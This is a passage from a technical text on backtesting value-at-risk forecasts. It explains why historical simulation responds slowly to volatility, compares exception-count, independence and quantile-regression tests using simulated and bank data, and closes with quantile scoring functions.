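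Pritsker's propositions imply that, when volatility in a GARCH market is at its long-run level, historical simulation misses an increase in the true VaR on about 31% of days. He also worked out how large the missed increases are. Starting from the long-run level, a return of $z$ standard deviations multiplies the variance by $1+a(z^2-1)$, where $a$ is the GARCH weight on the latest squared return. The VaR therefore rises by at least a fraction $x$ when $z^2 \ge 1+(x^2+2x)/a$. Historical simulation responds only to losses above the forecast, which have probability $\alpha$. For moderate $x$, the probability of an increase that it misses is

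$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{1+\frac{x^2+2x}{a}}\right)-\alpha,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the average $a$ of the ten exchange rates he studied, 0.118, the forecast misses an increase of 15% or more on about 4% of days. For the lira, whose $a$ was the highest, it misses an increase of 25% or more equally often. Most missed increases are small. They average 5.5% for the pound and 3.8% for the yen. But the forecast can miss several in a row, and the errors then add up.

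### Two hundred years of simulated exchange rates

Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily returns for each of nine currencies against the dollar to find out how large the errors become. He used the GARCH models he had fitted to real data, and left out the lira because its simulated volatility grew without limit.

The table averages his results for the nine currencies. The typical error is the root mean squared error as a percentage of the true VaR. The last column gives the correlation between daily changes in the forecast and in the true VaR, which measures how promptly the forecast responds.

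| Method | Exception rate at 1% | Typical error | Correlation of daily changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, equal weights | 1.58% | 33% | 0.22 |
| Historical simulation, weights decaying at 0.99 | 1.41% | 28% | 0.31 |
| Historical simulation, weights decaying at 0.97 | 1.95% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Normal, equal weights | 1.82% | 33% | 0.57 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 1.45% | 25% | 0.88 |
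| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.97$ | 1.26% | 16% | 0.95 |

An exception rate of 1.58% means about four exceptions a year instead of 2.5. If exceptions were independent, it would take nearly five years of data for that rate to be two standard errors above 1%. The count also doesn't reveal that the forecast is typically off by a third. Exception rates can also rank methods misleadingly. Historical simulation with a decay factor of 0.97 has the worst exception rate of the six methods, but its typical error is smaller than that of plain historical simulation.

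In a two-year stretch of the simulated pound, the true VaR was between 40% and 100% higher than the historical simulation forecast for about 50 trading days in a row. Over the full 200 years, the forecast for the pound was more than 25% too low about 10% of the time. But it was too high slightly more often than too low, and by larger amounts, so an average over all days would make the method look conservative and hide long periods when it underestimated risk.

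The errors persisted much longer than one would infer from the exceptions. For the pound, the correlation between the error on one day and the error 50 days later was about 0.5, but the correlation between an exception on one day and an exception on any of the next six days was only 0.02 to 0.03. Even when a forecast is half of what it should be, most days pass without an exception, which also makes it harder for tests to detect clusters.

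Pritsker's simulated returns have normal noise, which suits the EWMA because that method assumes it. Real returns have more extreme moves, so forecasts from an EWMA with a normal multiplier tend to be too low at the 1% level. He thought this was almost certainly why Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw had found their own method better on real data. The low correlations in the table come from the way historical simulation uses past losses, so they do not depend on the EWMA's advantage in the simulation.

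### Why a longer backtest does not help

A test is consistent if its chance of rejecting a wrong forecast approaches 100% as data accumulate. Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in backtesting historical simulation VaR models*, proved that the unconditional backtest, which checks only the exception rate, is never consistent for historical simulation. They also proved that its chance of rejecting the wrong forecast can fall below its nominal level in large samples, so a wrong forecast could pass a 5% test more often than a correct one.

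More data do not help because the test detects only a gap between the exception rate and the target. For a given gap, Kupiec's statistic grows in proportion to the number of days, so any persistent gap eventually leads to rejection. But historical simulation chooses the level that about 1% of past losses exceeded. If the future has the same mix of calm and turbulent days as the past, about 1% of future losses will exceed it too. Doubling the length of the backtest then doubles the number of exceptions and leaves the rate unchanged.

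With a fixed window of 250 days, the exception rate is slightly off target even if the market never changes. Tomorrow's loss is then equally likely to take any rank among itself and the 250 losses in the window, and it is an exception if it ranks in the top three, so the rate is 3/251, or 1.2%. A backtest of about 40 years could detect this difference, but it is a rounding effect that disappears as the window grows. Detecting it would not show that the forecast responds slowly to volatility.

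The power falls below the nominal level only if the exception count varies less than it would for a correct forecast. This happens in the two-state market if every year has exactly 25 turbulent days. The constant forecaster then has a 9.95% chance of an exception on each of those days and almost no chance on the other 225. The variance of the yearly count is 2.25, compared with 2.48 for the ideal forecaster, who has a 1% chance of an exception every day. Kupiec's test rejects the constant forecaster in 8.1% of years and the ideal forecaster in 9.5%. With many years of data, a 5% test rejects the constant forecaster 4.0% of the time and the ideal forecaster 5% of the time.

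Historical simulation also steadies the number of exceptions by correcting itself. Each exception raises the forecast, which makes further exceptions less likely, and the forecast falls again when large losses leave the window.

If turbulence comes in long spells, the exception count varies more and the test rejects the constant forecaster more often. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) states that a broad class of such tests has some power against dependence between days if and only if that dependence raises the long-run variance of the test statistic. For example, if the number of turbulent days varies independently from year to year, with a mean and standard deviation of 25, a 5% test over many years rejects the constant forecaster about 29% of the time. Adding more years does not raise that figure, because the forecaster's exception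 rate is still correct on average.

### Filtered historical simulation

Escanciano and Pei's theorem also covers filtered historical simulation, which Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper introduced in 1999 to make historical simulation respond to volatility. It divides each past return by the volatility estimated for its day, usually with a GARCH model. It then takes the empirical quantile of these rescaled returns and multiplies it by the volatility forecast for tomorrow. The forecast therefore changes every day, and by the right amount if the volatility model is right.

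If the volatility model is wrong, the empirical quantile shifts to keep the overall exception rate on target. Suppose a filter in the two-state market recognises turbulent days but puts their standard deviation at 2 instead of 3. The rescaled returns are then too large on turbulent days, which raises the 1% quantile of all rescaled returns from 2.33 to 2.52. The forecast is 2.52 on calm days and 5.03 on turbulent ones. Exceptions occur on 0.59% of calm days and 4.7% of turbulent days, and the overall rate is 1.00%. The overall rate stays correct with any filter, however bad, as long as the quantile comes from returns rescaled by that filter.

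Even with a correct filter, the forecasts can be wrong. Pritsker tested the method under ideal conditions, with the GARCH parameters and the current volatility known exactly, and used it to forecast the 1% VaR over ten days from two years of simulated returns. The forecast was too low about two-thirds of the time, by about 10% on average, and too high 28% of the time, by about 9%. He attributes the errors to the lack of extreme returns in the sample. Five hundred observations contain nothing beyond roughly the 0.2% and 99.8% quantiles, but about 4% of ten-day paths include at least one day outside that range, and volatility rises the most on those paths.

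### Weighting the days

Escanciano and Pei proposed a backtest that gives days different weights, which it derives from the data. The two-state market illustrates why unequal weights can help. Suppose a backtester ignores calm days and rejects any forecast with at least two exceptions on the 25 turbulent days of a year. This test would reject the ideal forecaster with probability 2.6% and the constant forecaster with probability 73%, whereas Kupiec's test on the full year rejects the constant forecaster in one year out of twelve.

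This calculation assumes that the backtester knows which days were turbulent. With real data, the weights must be based on something observable before each day begins, such as recent volatility, and a poor choice would lose much of the advantage. Escanciano and Pei report good power for their weighting. A simulation study and an application to three US stocks supported their theorem. In that application, the Basel capital multipliers, which are based on the exception count, were too low because the count does not reflect the errors of historical simulation.

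### Five banks before and during the financial crisis

The same pattern appears in real banks' records. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines the daily trading results and 1% VaR forecasts that five large US banks gave to the Federal Reserve. The records begin in the early 2000s for most of the banks and run through the financial crisis. Three banks used standard historical simulation, one scaled it to give recent volatility more influence, and one simulated returns from an estimated distribution. The banks' data windows ranged from one to five years.

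Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so a backtest of the rate alone would have passed them. But almost all the exceptions came after the start of June 2007, which O'Brien and Szerszen took as the beginning of the crisis. A hypothetical bank with no exceptions on 1,200 quiet days and a 4% exception rate on the next 400 would have 16 exceptions in 1,600 days, which is exactly 1%.

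For comparison, they computed two forecasts from each bank's own trading results over the previous two years, one using historical simulation and the other a GARCH model with normal noise. The table gives the exception rates before and during the crisis. The fifth bank's earlier record was too short for the comparison.

| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before / crisis | Historical simulation, before / crisis | GARCH, before / crisis |
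|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% / 4.0% | 0.7% / 3.8% | 1.0% / 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% / 10.0% | 1.6% / 6.8% | 1.1% / 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 2.7% | 0.9% / 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% / 5.1% | 1.2% / 4.1% | 0.7% / 2.4% |
| 5 | – / 2.7% | – / 5.1% | – / 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaR forecasts were at least roughly twice the losses they should have matched. Part of the gap arose because the trading results included fees, commissions and interest, which are usually positive, while the VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. With that income included, these banks lost money on only 8% to 17% of days. The two comparison forecasts had exception rates closer to 1% because they were based on the same trading results that the backtest used.

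During the crisis, every method had too many exceptions, and none of the GARCH forecasts had a rate statistically compatible with 1%. GARCH still did better overall, especially for banks 2 and 4, which suffered extreme losses. Its exceptions showed little sign of clustering for four of the five banks, while those of the historical simulation benchmark clustered for all five. Cutting the benchmark's window from two years to one lowered its exception rate for some banks but did not remove the clusters.

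O'Brien and Berkowitz had found much the same in an earlier study of US banks between 1998 and 2000. The banks' forecasts were conservative overall, with a cluster of exceptions after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

### Which changes in volatility the forecasts followed

O'Brien and Szerszen measured how quickly each forecast moved by splitting its variance by frequency. A filter separates a daily series into fluctuations of different lengths, such as those that repeat within 5, 21 or 63 trading days (63 is about a quarter). Each part's share is its variance divided by the total. A forecast that drifts slowly over a year has nearly all its variance in fluctuations longer than a quarter. They used the absolute value of each day's trading result as a measure of actual volatility.

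| Series, crisis period | Share of variance within 5 days | Share within 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute daily trading result | 40–60% | 80–98% |
| Banks' own VaR | 1–3% | 10–22% |
| Historical simulation, 2 years | about 0.1% | 3–12% |
| GARCH | 6–28% | 32–90% |

Most of the variation in the five banks' trading results took place within a quarter, while their VaR forecasts moved mainly over longer periods. The forecasts rose together during the crisis, but over months, and the correlation between any two banks' forecasts was between 0.58 and 0.82. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute these high correlations to all the banks' forecasts responding slowly. They doubt that such a gradual rise could have forced the banks to sell at the same time, as some economists had feared would happen if VaR forecasts all jumped at once in a crisis.

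The banks' forecasts moved more than the historical simulation benchmark, even though most of the banks used historical simulation. This is probably because a bank applies past price changes to its current positions every day, so its forecast changes when its traders buy or sell. The benchmark changed only by adding the newest trading result and dropping the oldest.

A forecast should not match the first row of the table, however, because a single day's result is a very noisy measure of volatility. In the two-state market, the true VaR does not change during a turbulent spell, while the absolute return jumps around every day. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have a smaller share of its variance within five days than the returns do. The GARCH shares are closer to those of the trading results, which explains why GARCH had fewer exceptions, but some of that quick movement could also be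 a response to noise.

### The overshoot of GARCH

O'Brien and Szerszen found that during the crisis, the correlation between the GARCH volatility forecast and its error (the absolute trading result minus the forecast) ranged from −0.31 to −0.79. The higher the forecast, the more it tended to exceed the absolute trading result. Before the crisis, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.05.

Part of the negative correlation comes from the measure itself. If returns are normal, the average absolute return is only 0.8 standard deviations, so even a perfect volatility forecast exceeds the average absolute return by more when volatility is high. For forecasts that varied as much as these did in the crisis, this effect alone would give a correlation of about −0.2. The correlations for banks 2 and 4 are much more negative, at −0.75 and −0.79. Both banks had enormous one-day losses, and the GARCH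 forecast rose sharply after each one and took a long time to come down.

This overshoot reduced the number of exceptions. For bank 4 in the crisis, the GARCH forecast averaged 3.06 in units of the bank's standardised trading results, while the bank's own VaR averaged 0.97. The exception rate was 2.4% with GARCH and 5.1% with the bank's own forecast. Yet the GARCH forecast was almost uncorrelated with the size of the next day's result (−0.04). Banks 1, 3 and 5 had no such extreme losses, and their own forecasts were correlated with the size of the next day's result. The correlation was higher than GARCH's for banks 3 and 5 and slightly lower for bank 1.

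O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a GARCH model with Student-t noise. In this model a huge loss can count as a rare draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, so it need not imply that volatility has risen much. The forecast reacted less to the extreme losses at banks 2 and 4. For bank 2, its crisis average fell from 3.02 to 1.70 and the exception rate rose from 3.4% to 7.1%. For bank 4, the average fell from 3.06 to 1.40 and the exception rate rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. The model without Student-t noise therefore had the better exception rate at both banks, even though it overshot more.

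## Tests of when exceptions occur

The constant forecaster in the two-state market has exceptions on exactly 1% of days. But anyone who noticed that a turbulent spell had begun would have known that the chance of an exception the next day was nearly 10%. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring the chance of an exception to be $\alpha$ every day, given everything known the evening before.

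To turn that into a test, write the day's hit as

$$H_t = \mathbf{1}\{L_t > V_t\} - \alpha,$$

which is 0.99 on a day with an exception and −0.01 on any other day at the 1% level. If the forecast is right, $H_t$ averages zero whatever happened before. It is then uncorrelated with every quantity known the day before, whether that is yesterday's exception, last month's volatility or the forecast itself. Nobody can check all such quantities, so each test picks a few and asks whether they help to predict exceptions. Dimitriadis and Puke show that the common backtests differ mainly in this choice.

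| Test | What should not help to predict an exception |
|---|---|
| Kupiec | Nothing checked; $H_t$ must only average zero |
| Christoffersen | Whether yesterday had an exception |
| Dynamic quantile | Exceptions on each of the last four days |
| Dynamic quantile with forecast | The same, and today's forecast |
| Quantile regression | Today's forecast, used to explain the size of the loss |

### Christoffersen's test on 500 days

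Peter Christoffersen's test of 1998 compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that follow a quiet day. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of such days and $x_1$ and $x_0$ the exceptions among them. If exceptions have probability $p_1$ after an exception and $p_0$ after a quiet day, the likelihood of the observed series is

$$\ell(p_0,p_1) = (1-p_0)^{n_0-x_0}\,p_0^{x_0}\,(1-p_1)^{n_1-x_1}\,p_1^{x_1}.$$

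The test statistic is twice the log of a likelihood ratio. The numerator is this likelihood at the two observed rates, and the denominator is the likelihood with both rates set to the overall rate. The 5% threshold is 3.84, as in Kupiec's test.

If 500 days contain five exceptions, none on the first or last day, the exception rate is exactly 1%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero regardless of when they occur. Of the 499 days after the first, five follow an exception and 494 follow a day without one.

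| Arrangement of the five exceptions | Exceptions after a quiet day | Exceptions after an exception | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over two years | 5 of 494 | 0 of 5 | 0.10 |
| Every second day for nine days | 5 of 494 | 0 of 5 | 0.10 |
| One adjacent pair, the rest scattered | 4 of 494 | 1 of 5 | 4.48 |
| Five days in a row | 1 of 494 | 4 of 5 | 36.6 |

When five exceptions in 500 days fall in a row, the exception rate is 0.2% after a day without an exception and 80% after a day with one. The log-likelihood is −9.70 with these two rates and −27.99 with a common rate, and twice the difference is 36.6. A single pair of exceptions on consecutive days is enough to reject independence. When a correct forecast has five exceptions in 500 days, at least one such pair occurs about 4% of the time.

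A joint version of the test compares both rates with the 1% target instead of with each other. Its 5% threshold is 5.99. The overall rate in this example is on target, so the joint statistics match those in the table to two decimals, and the series with one adjacent pair now passes. Campbell gives a similar case for a 5% value-at-risk forecast, with exceptions on 20% of days after an exception and on 4.2% of other days. With a year of data, the independence test detects the problem 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. The joint test is less powerful here because it also checks for a wrong average, and the average is right.

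### Clusters with gaps

Five exceptions in nine days would alarm a risk manager, but if they fall on alternate days, Christoffersen's statistic is the same as if they were scattered over two years. Campbell notes more generally that an independence test detects only the kind of dependence it was designed for.

A slow forecast should produce gaps of this sort. Suppose the turbulent spells in the two-state market last 25 days on average and are equally likely to end on any day. After an exception, the constant forecaster has a 9.5% probability of another the next day. That is far above 1%, but it produces only about one pair of exceptions on consecutive days for every two 500-day backtests. The probability falls slowly, to 8.1% five days after the exception, so an exception several days ago is nearly as informative as one yesterday.

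The dynamic quantile test of Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, checks several possible predictors of exceptions at once. It regresses $H_t$, which is $1-\alpha$ on exception days and $-\alpha$ on other days, on a constant and the chosen predictors, then divides the sum of the squared fitted values by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. For a correct forecast and a long sample, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per regressor, including the constant. Against the constant forecaster over 500 days, including yesterday's exception as a predictor raises the statistic by about 3.7 more than chance would, and including exceptions from each of the last four days raises it by about 10. The 5% thresholds are 5.99 and 11.07, so even with four days of history the test rejects the constant forecaster only about half the time or a little less. A regressor that recorded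 whether the market was turbulent would raise the statistic by about 45.

In Dimitriadis and Puke's data, the 1% historical simulation forecasts for S&P 500 futures passed when the test used one day of history but failed when it used four.

Another approach uses the number of days between exceptions. If the probability of an exception is always 1% a day, the chance of one in the next ten days is 9.6% whether the last one came ten days ago or a hundred. Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier built a test on this in 2004, with the alternative that the chance falls as time passes since the last exception. In one of their simulations, which Campbell reports, the test detected an inaccurate forecast 46% of the time, against 28% for Christoffersen's earlier test.

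Engle and Manganelli's own data contain a good example of a forecast that looks fine until one asks when its exceptions occur. They fitted four forecasting rules to daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 from 1986 on and kept the last 500 days, up to April 1999, for testing. One rule, which they call adaptive, reacts only to exceptions:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \beta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{L_t > V_t\} - \alpha\bigr).$$

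A slightly smoothed version, estimated for the S&P 500 at the 1% level, gave $\beta = 0.56$. An exception raises the forecast by about 0.55 percentage points, whatever the size of the loss. Each quiet day lowers it by less than 0.006 percentage points, so it takes 99 quiet days to undo one exception.

The adaptive rule had the best exception rate of the four rules on the S&P 500, 1.2% against 1.6% to 1.8% for the others. But Engle and Manganelli's test, which used a constant, the forecast and the last four days' exceptions, rejected it most firmly, with a p-value of 0.0035. The other three had p-values between 0.019 and 0.048. They concluded from the adaptive rule's results that the number of exceptions alone can be a poor guide to the quality of a VaR model.

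### A random forecast that passes

Engle and Manganelli also describe a deliberately useless forecast that passes every test based on past exceptions alone. Each morning the forecaster draws a random number to set the VaR. With probability 99%, the stated VaR is too high for any loss to exceed, say 1,000% of the portfolio's value. With probability 1%, it is say −1,000%, which amounts to predicting an enormous gain. Exceptions therefore occur on exactly the days when the low figure is drawn.

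Exceptions then occur on 1% of days and are independent because the draws are independent. Kupiec's test, Christoffersen's test, the duration test and the dynamic quantile test with any number of past exceptions all reject this forecast about as often as they reject a correct one. The random forecast is a counterexample to the claim in Campbell's review that a forecast must be accurate if its exceptions are independent and have the right frequency.

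Its flaw appears as soon as one looks at the forecast and the exceptions together. Once the number is out, the chance of an exception is either 0 or 1, never 1%. The forecast is among the things known before the day begins, so conditional coverage fails in the worst possible way. If the tester adds the forecast to the regression, it predicts every exception perfectly. Over 500 days with five exceptions, the statistic is

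$$\frac{5\times 0.99^2 + 495\times 0.01^2}{0.0099} = 500,$$

while the 5% threshold with a constant, the forecast and four past exceptions is 12.6.

Dimitriadis and Puke credit the version of the test that includes the forecast to a 2005 paper by Kuester and colleagues, but Engle and Manganelli had already included the forecast in their own test on the 500 held-out days.

The random forecast matters because it is the extreme case of a common problem, noise in the forecast. Suppose a calm market has a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster flips a coin each morning to state either 2.07 or 3.09 instead of 2.33. Exceptions occur on 1.9% of the days with the lower number and 0.1% of the others. They are independent and average 1%, so the noise cannot be detected from their dates alone. Testing whether exceptions depend on the forecast raises the statistic by about 4 over 500 days, against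 a threshold of 5.99, so a two-year backtest would often miss the noise.

Adding the forecast to the regression does not help detect a forecaster who always reports the same value, because the regression already contains a constant. Past exceptions can help, but a measure of volatility works much better. Engle and Manganelli suggest adding a rolling standard deviation or a GARCH estimate, and indicator variables for calendar years to check that each year has the expected proportion of exceptions.

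### Regressing the loss on the forecast

A hit records only whether the loss was larger than the forecast. Gaglianone and colleagues proposed a test in 2011 that keeps the size of the loss. It fits a line for the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the loss given the forecast,

$$Q_{1-\alpha}(L_t \mid V_t) = b_0 + b_1 V_t,$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level that the loss exceeds with probability $\alpha$. If the forecast is right, $b_0 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1$, because on days when the forecaster states 4 the level exceeded 1% of the time should be 4.

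In the two-state market, the doubling forecaster states 2.33 on calm days, which is right, and 13.96 on turbulent days, when the true VaR is 6.98. With unlimited data, this regression would find the line that gives the true VaR on both kinds of day, with $b_0 = 1.40$ and $b_1 = 0.40$, so the forecast moves two and a half times as much as it should. For the halving forecaster, $b_0 = -6.98$ and $b_1 = 4$, because the forecast covers only a quarter of the distance between the calm and turbulent VaR. The constant forecaster passes this test too, because the slope cannot be estimated and 3.85 is the level that 1% of all losses exceed.

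Because the regression uses the sizes of losses, it can detect a forecast that is too high. In 500 days with 50 turbulent ones, the fitted line passes through the largest of the 50 turbulent losses. That loss is typically about 6.6, less than half the doubling forecaster's 13.96. The test may not find this gap significant, because it has to estimate how densely the losses lie around the 1% quantile, where there are very few.

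### Missing exceptions

A value-at-risk forecast that rises too slowly when volatility increases produces too many exceptions, close together. One that rises too far or falls too slowly produces too few. At the 1% level, the missing exceptions are very hard to detect, because even a correct forecast produces no exception on about 99 days out of 100.

The EWMA forecast with $\lambda = 0.94$ is still 64% too high 25 days after turbulence ends. It will almost certainly have no exceptions in those 25 days, but a perfect forecast of the 1% VaR also has none with probability 78%. This probability falls below 5% only after 299 days, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. For a 5% VaR, 59 days are enough, which is one reason to backtest a higher level as well.

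The halving and doubling forecasters illustrate this asymmetry. Suppose a test uses a constant and the forecast, which in effect checks calm and turbulent days separately. Over 500 days, 50 of them turbulent, the halving forecaster's expected excess of exceptions raises the statistic by about 64, more than ten times the threshold of 5.99. The doubling forecaster's missing exceptions raise it by 0.5. After ten years, the test rejects the doubling forecaster about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would reject the ideal one. The missing exceptions alone would take 593 turbulent days, or about 24 years, to reach the threshold.

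Independence tests are no better at detecting overshoot. The doubling forecaster's exceptions all fall on calm days, when they occur independently with probability 1%. The only sign of overshoot in their dates is that none fall on the one day in ten that is not calm.

Some tests, such as the Basel traffic light, are designed not to penalize too few exceptions. Dimitriadis and Puke also list a one-sided test by Nolde and Ziegel (2017), which includes the forecast and rejects only when exceptions are too frequent.

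### Power on simulated trading desks

In *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007) estimated how often these tests catch a slow forecast in samples of realistic length. They had daily results and 1% VaR forecasts from four securities trading desks of a large international bank that used historical simulation, covering between 623 and 873 days from 2001 on. They fitted each desk's results with a GARCH model that had Student-t noise and responded differently to gains and losses. From each model they simulated 10,000 histories per sample length, forecast VaR by 250-day historical simulation and ran the tests.

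One study simulated the thresholds for its tests so that each would reject a correct forecast 10% of the time. With thresholds from large-sample theory and 250 days of 1% value-at-risk forecasts, Christoffersen's joint test rejected a correct forecast only 5% of the time, and one of the duration tests did so 53% of the time.

The table shows how often four of the tests rejected historical simulation at the 1% level, giving the range across the four desks. The last test, named after Engle and Manganelli's CAViaR, uses yesterday's exception and today's forecast to predict today's exception.

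| Test | 250 days | 500 days | 1,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen, joint | 7–23% | 6–21% | 3–20% |
| Correlation with the last five days | 12–32% | 15–42% | 13–60% |
| Days between exceptions (geometric) | 14–41% | 8–41% | 4–60% |
| Yesterday's exception and today's forecast | 33–47% | 33–45% | 62–74% |

Christoffersen's test is weak throughout, and for one desk it rejects historical simulation less often than it would reject a correct forecast. Using six years of data does not make it stronger. The test in the last row uses the same information plus today's forecast, so the whole difference between the two tests comes from the forecast. A likely reason is that the forecast is noisy. The third-largest of 250 losses has a standard error of about 10% of the VaR even when volatility is constant, and exceptions are more frequent on days when this estimate happens to be low.

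Even the best test fails to reject historical simulation more than half the time with one or two years of data, and 26% to 38% of the time with six. At the 5% level, the failure rate with six years of data falls to between 15% and 29%.

These figures make the tests look slightly better than they are. None of the tests in the table can be computed for a sample with no exceptions, and Berkowitz and colleagues left such samples out. For the best test, this removed 6% to 14% of the 250-day samples at the 1% level, including the years in which historical simulation's forecasts were far too high.

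The four real desks had 9, 5, 1 and 4 exceptions, while correct forecasts would have produced about 9, 8, 6 and 6. No test that used one desk's data alone rejected the forecasts for the first two desks, but a version that included the VaR forecasts of all four desks rejected the second desk's, with a p-value of 0.04. Several tests rejected the forecasts for the third desk, which had one exception in 623 days. With a correct forecast, the chance of so few exceptions is about 1.4%. The tests detected the missing exceptions in this case, but it took two and a half years of forecasts that were too high.

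For the fourth desk, the correlation with the last five days gave a p-value of 0.009, while Christoffersen's test gave 0.37. The desk's few exceptions were evidently close together but not on consecutive days.

### Monitoring every day

All these tests assume that each sample is tested only once. A supervisor who wants to catch a slow forecast during a crisis has to keep checking, and repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A 5% test applied to each of ten separate years has a 40% chance of rejecting a correct forecast at least once.

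*Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) monitors VaR forecasts together with forecasts of CoVaR, the VaR of one loss on days when another has exceeded its own VaR. It applies a test to a moving window of fixed length, beginning once the first window is full, and sets the threshold to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The threshold can be found by simulation, without a large-sample approximation, because the distribution of exceptions under a correct forecast is known exactly. A moving window is well suited to detecting forecasts that respond slowly to volatility, because years of quiet data do not dilute a new cluster of exceptions.

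*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) develops tests for expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The tests accumulate evidence from the sizes of large losses, and a supervisor can stop them at any time without raising the rate of false rejections.

A simpler version of such a test can be used for VaR. A supervisor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on exceptions only on turbulent days, at odds that are fair if the probability of an exception is 1%. An exception multiplies the stake by 10, and a turbulent day without one multiplies it by 0.909. With a correct forecast, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the supervisor watches. Against the constant forecaster, whose exceptions fall on 10% of turbulent days, the stake typically reaches 20 after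 about 21 turbulent days. The supervisor must judge each morning whether the market is turbulent, and poor judgement slows detection but does not cause extra false alarms.

The expected shortfall tests check for forecasts that understate risk. The supervisor could also bet that a VaR forecast is too high, but each day without an exception would multiply the stake by only 1.01, so the stake would again need 299 such days in a row to reach 20.

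## What the mean quantile score measures

Unlike a count of exceptions, the mean quantile score depends on how far each loss was from the forecast, on quiet days as well as on days with an exception. The score for one day is

$$S(V,L)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(L-V) & \text{if } L>V,\\ \alpha\,(V-L) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the mean quantile score is its average over all forecast days. At the 1% level, each percentage point of loss above the forecast costs 0.99, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds the loss costs 0.01. With a forecast of 2.33, a day on which prices do not move costs 0.023, a loss of 2.4 costs 0.07 and a loss of 5 costs 2.65.

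The same formula can take another form:

$$S(V,L)=\alpha V+\max(L-V,\,0)-\alpha L .$$

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Nolde and Ziegel (2017) omit it in *Elicitability and backtesting*. The remaining score is 1% of the capital $V$ plus any loss in excess of $V$.

### Why the true VaR has the lowest expected score

A scoring function is consistent for a quantile if forecasting the true quantile gives the lowest possible expected score, and strictly consistent if every other forecast gives a higher one. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls consistency critically important, because without it a forecaster could get a better expected score by stating something other than the true quantile.

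For the quantile score, the proof takes a few lines. The expected uncovered loss $E[\max(L-V,0)]$ equals $\int_V^\infty P(L>v)\,dv$. Raising $V$ slightly therefore reduces it at the rate $P(L>V)$, while the charge on capital rises at the rate $\alpha$. The slope of the expected score is the difference,

$$\frac{d}{dV}\,E[S(V,L)]=\alpha-P(L>V).$$

If the forecast is too low, losses exceed it with probability above $\alpha$, so the slope is negative and a higher forecast would improve the score. If the forecast is too high, the slope is positive. The minimum is at the $V$ that losses exceed with probability exactly $\alpha$, which is the true VaR by definition. It is the only minimum unless the distribution has a gap there.

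Adding up the slope between the true VaR, $V^*$, and the forecast gives the expected cost of an error, often called the regret:

$$E[S(V,L)]-E[S(V^*,L)]=\int_{V^*}^{V}\bigl(\alpha-P(L>v)\bigr)\,dv .$$

In terms of returns, the regret is the integral of $F-\alpha$ from the true quantile to the forecast quantile $-V$, where $F$ is the distribution function. It is never negative, and it grows as the forecast moves away from the truth in either direction. Ehm and colleagues call this property order sensitivity. It guarantees that the closer of two forecasts has the lower expected score if both are too high or both are too low. It does not determine which forecast has the lower expected score when one is too high and the other is too low.

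The argument applies to each day separately, using that day's probabilities. Forecasters therefore cannot offset an error on one day with an opposite error on another, as they can with the exception rate. In the two-state market, the forecaster who states only 60% of the true VaR on turbulent days but the correct VaR on calm days has an expected score 23% above the ideal forecaster's. Increasing the calm-day forecast from 2.33 to 2.87 lowers the exception rate from 1.7% to exactly 1%, but raises the expected score to 30% above the ideal.

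### The price of too much and too little

For normal returns with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a forecast of $V=k\sigma$, the expected score is

$$\sigma\bigl[\varphi(k)-k\,(\Phi(-k)-\alpha)\bigr],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function. At the true VaR, $\Phi(-k)=\alpha$ and the expected score is $\sigma\varphi(2.326)$, or $0.0267\,\sigma$. Since the whole expression is proportional to $\sigma$, a given percentage error in the forecast raises the expected score by the same percentage in any market with normal returns.

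| Forecast relative to the true 1% VaR | Probability of an exception | Increase in the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 12.2% | 171% |
| 25% too low | 4.1% | 27% |
| 10% too low | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 10% too high | 0.52% | 2.3% |
| 25% too high | 0.18% | 11% |
| 50% too high | 0.02% | 31% |
| 100% too high | 0.0002% | 75% |

Small errors in a VaR forecast raise the expected score only slightly, and by roughly the same amount in both directions, because the exception probability near the true VaR is close to $\alpha$ and the slope of the expected score is therefore close to zero. Once the forecast is so high that exceptions practically stop, each further percentage point adds about 0.01 to the expected score, and never more. Below the true VaR, each further point adds more than the last, because exceptions become more frequent. A forecast that is twice the true VaR raises the expected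 score about as much as one that is 37% too low.

Because of this asymmetry, a slow response to rising volatility produces large regret. Suppose turbulence lasts 25 days and then ends. Historical simulation starts the turbulent period with a forecast of about 2.3 against a true VaR of 6.98, and its regret is about 0.33 a day. By the end of the period the forecast has risen to 3.9 and the regret is still 0.10 a day, for a total of roughly 5. The forecast then stays at 3.9 for most of the following year, when the true VaR is 2.33. The regret is then only 0.012 a day, but it adds up to 2.8 over 225 calm days. The average daily regret is about 17 times as high during the slow rise as during the slow fall.

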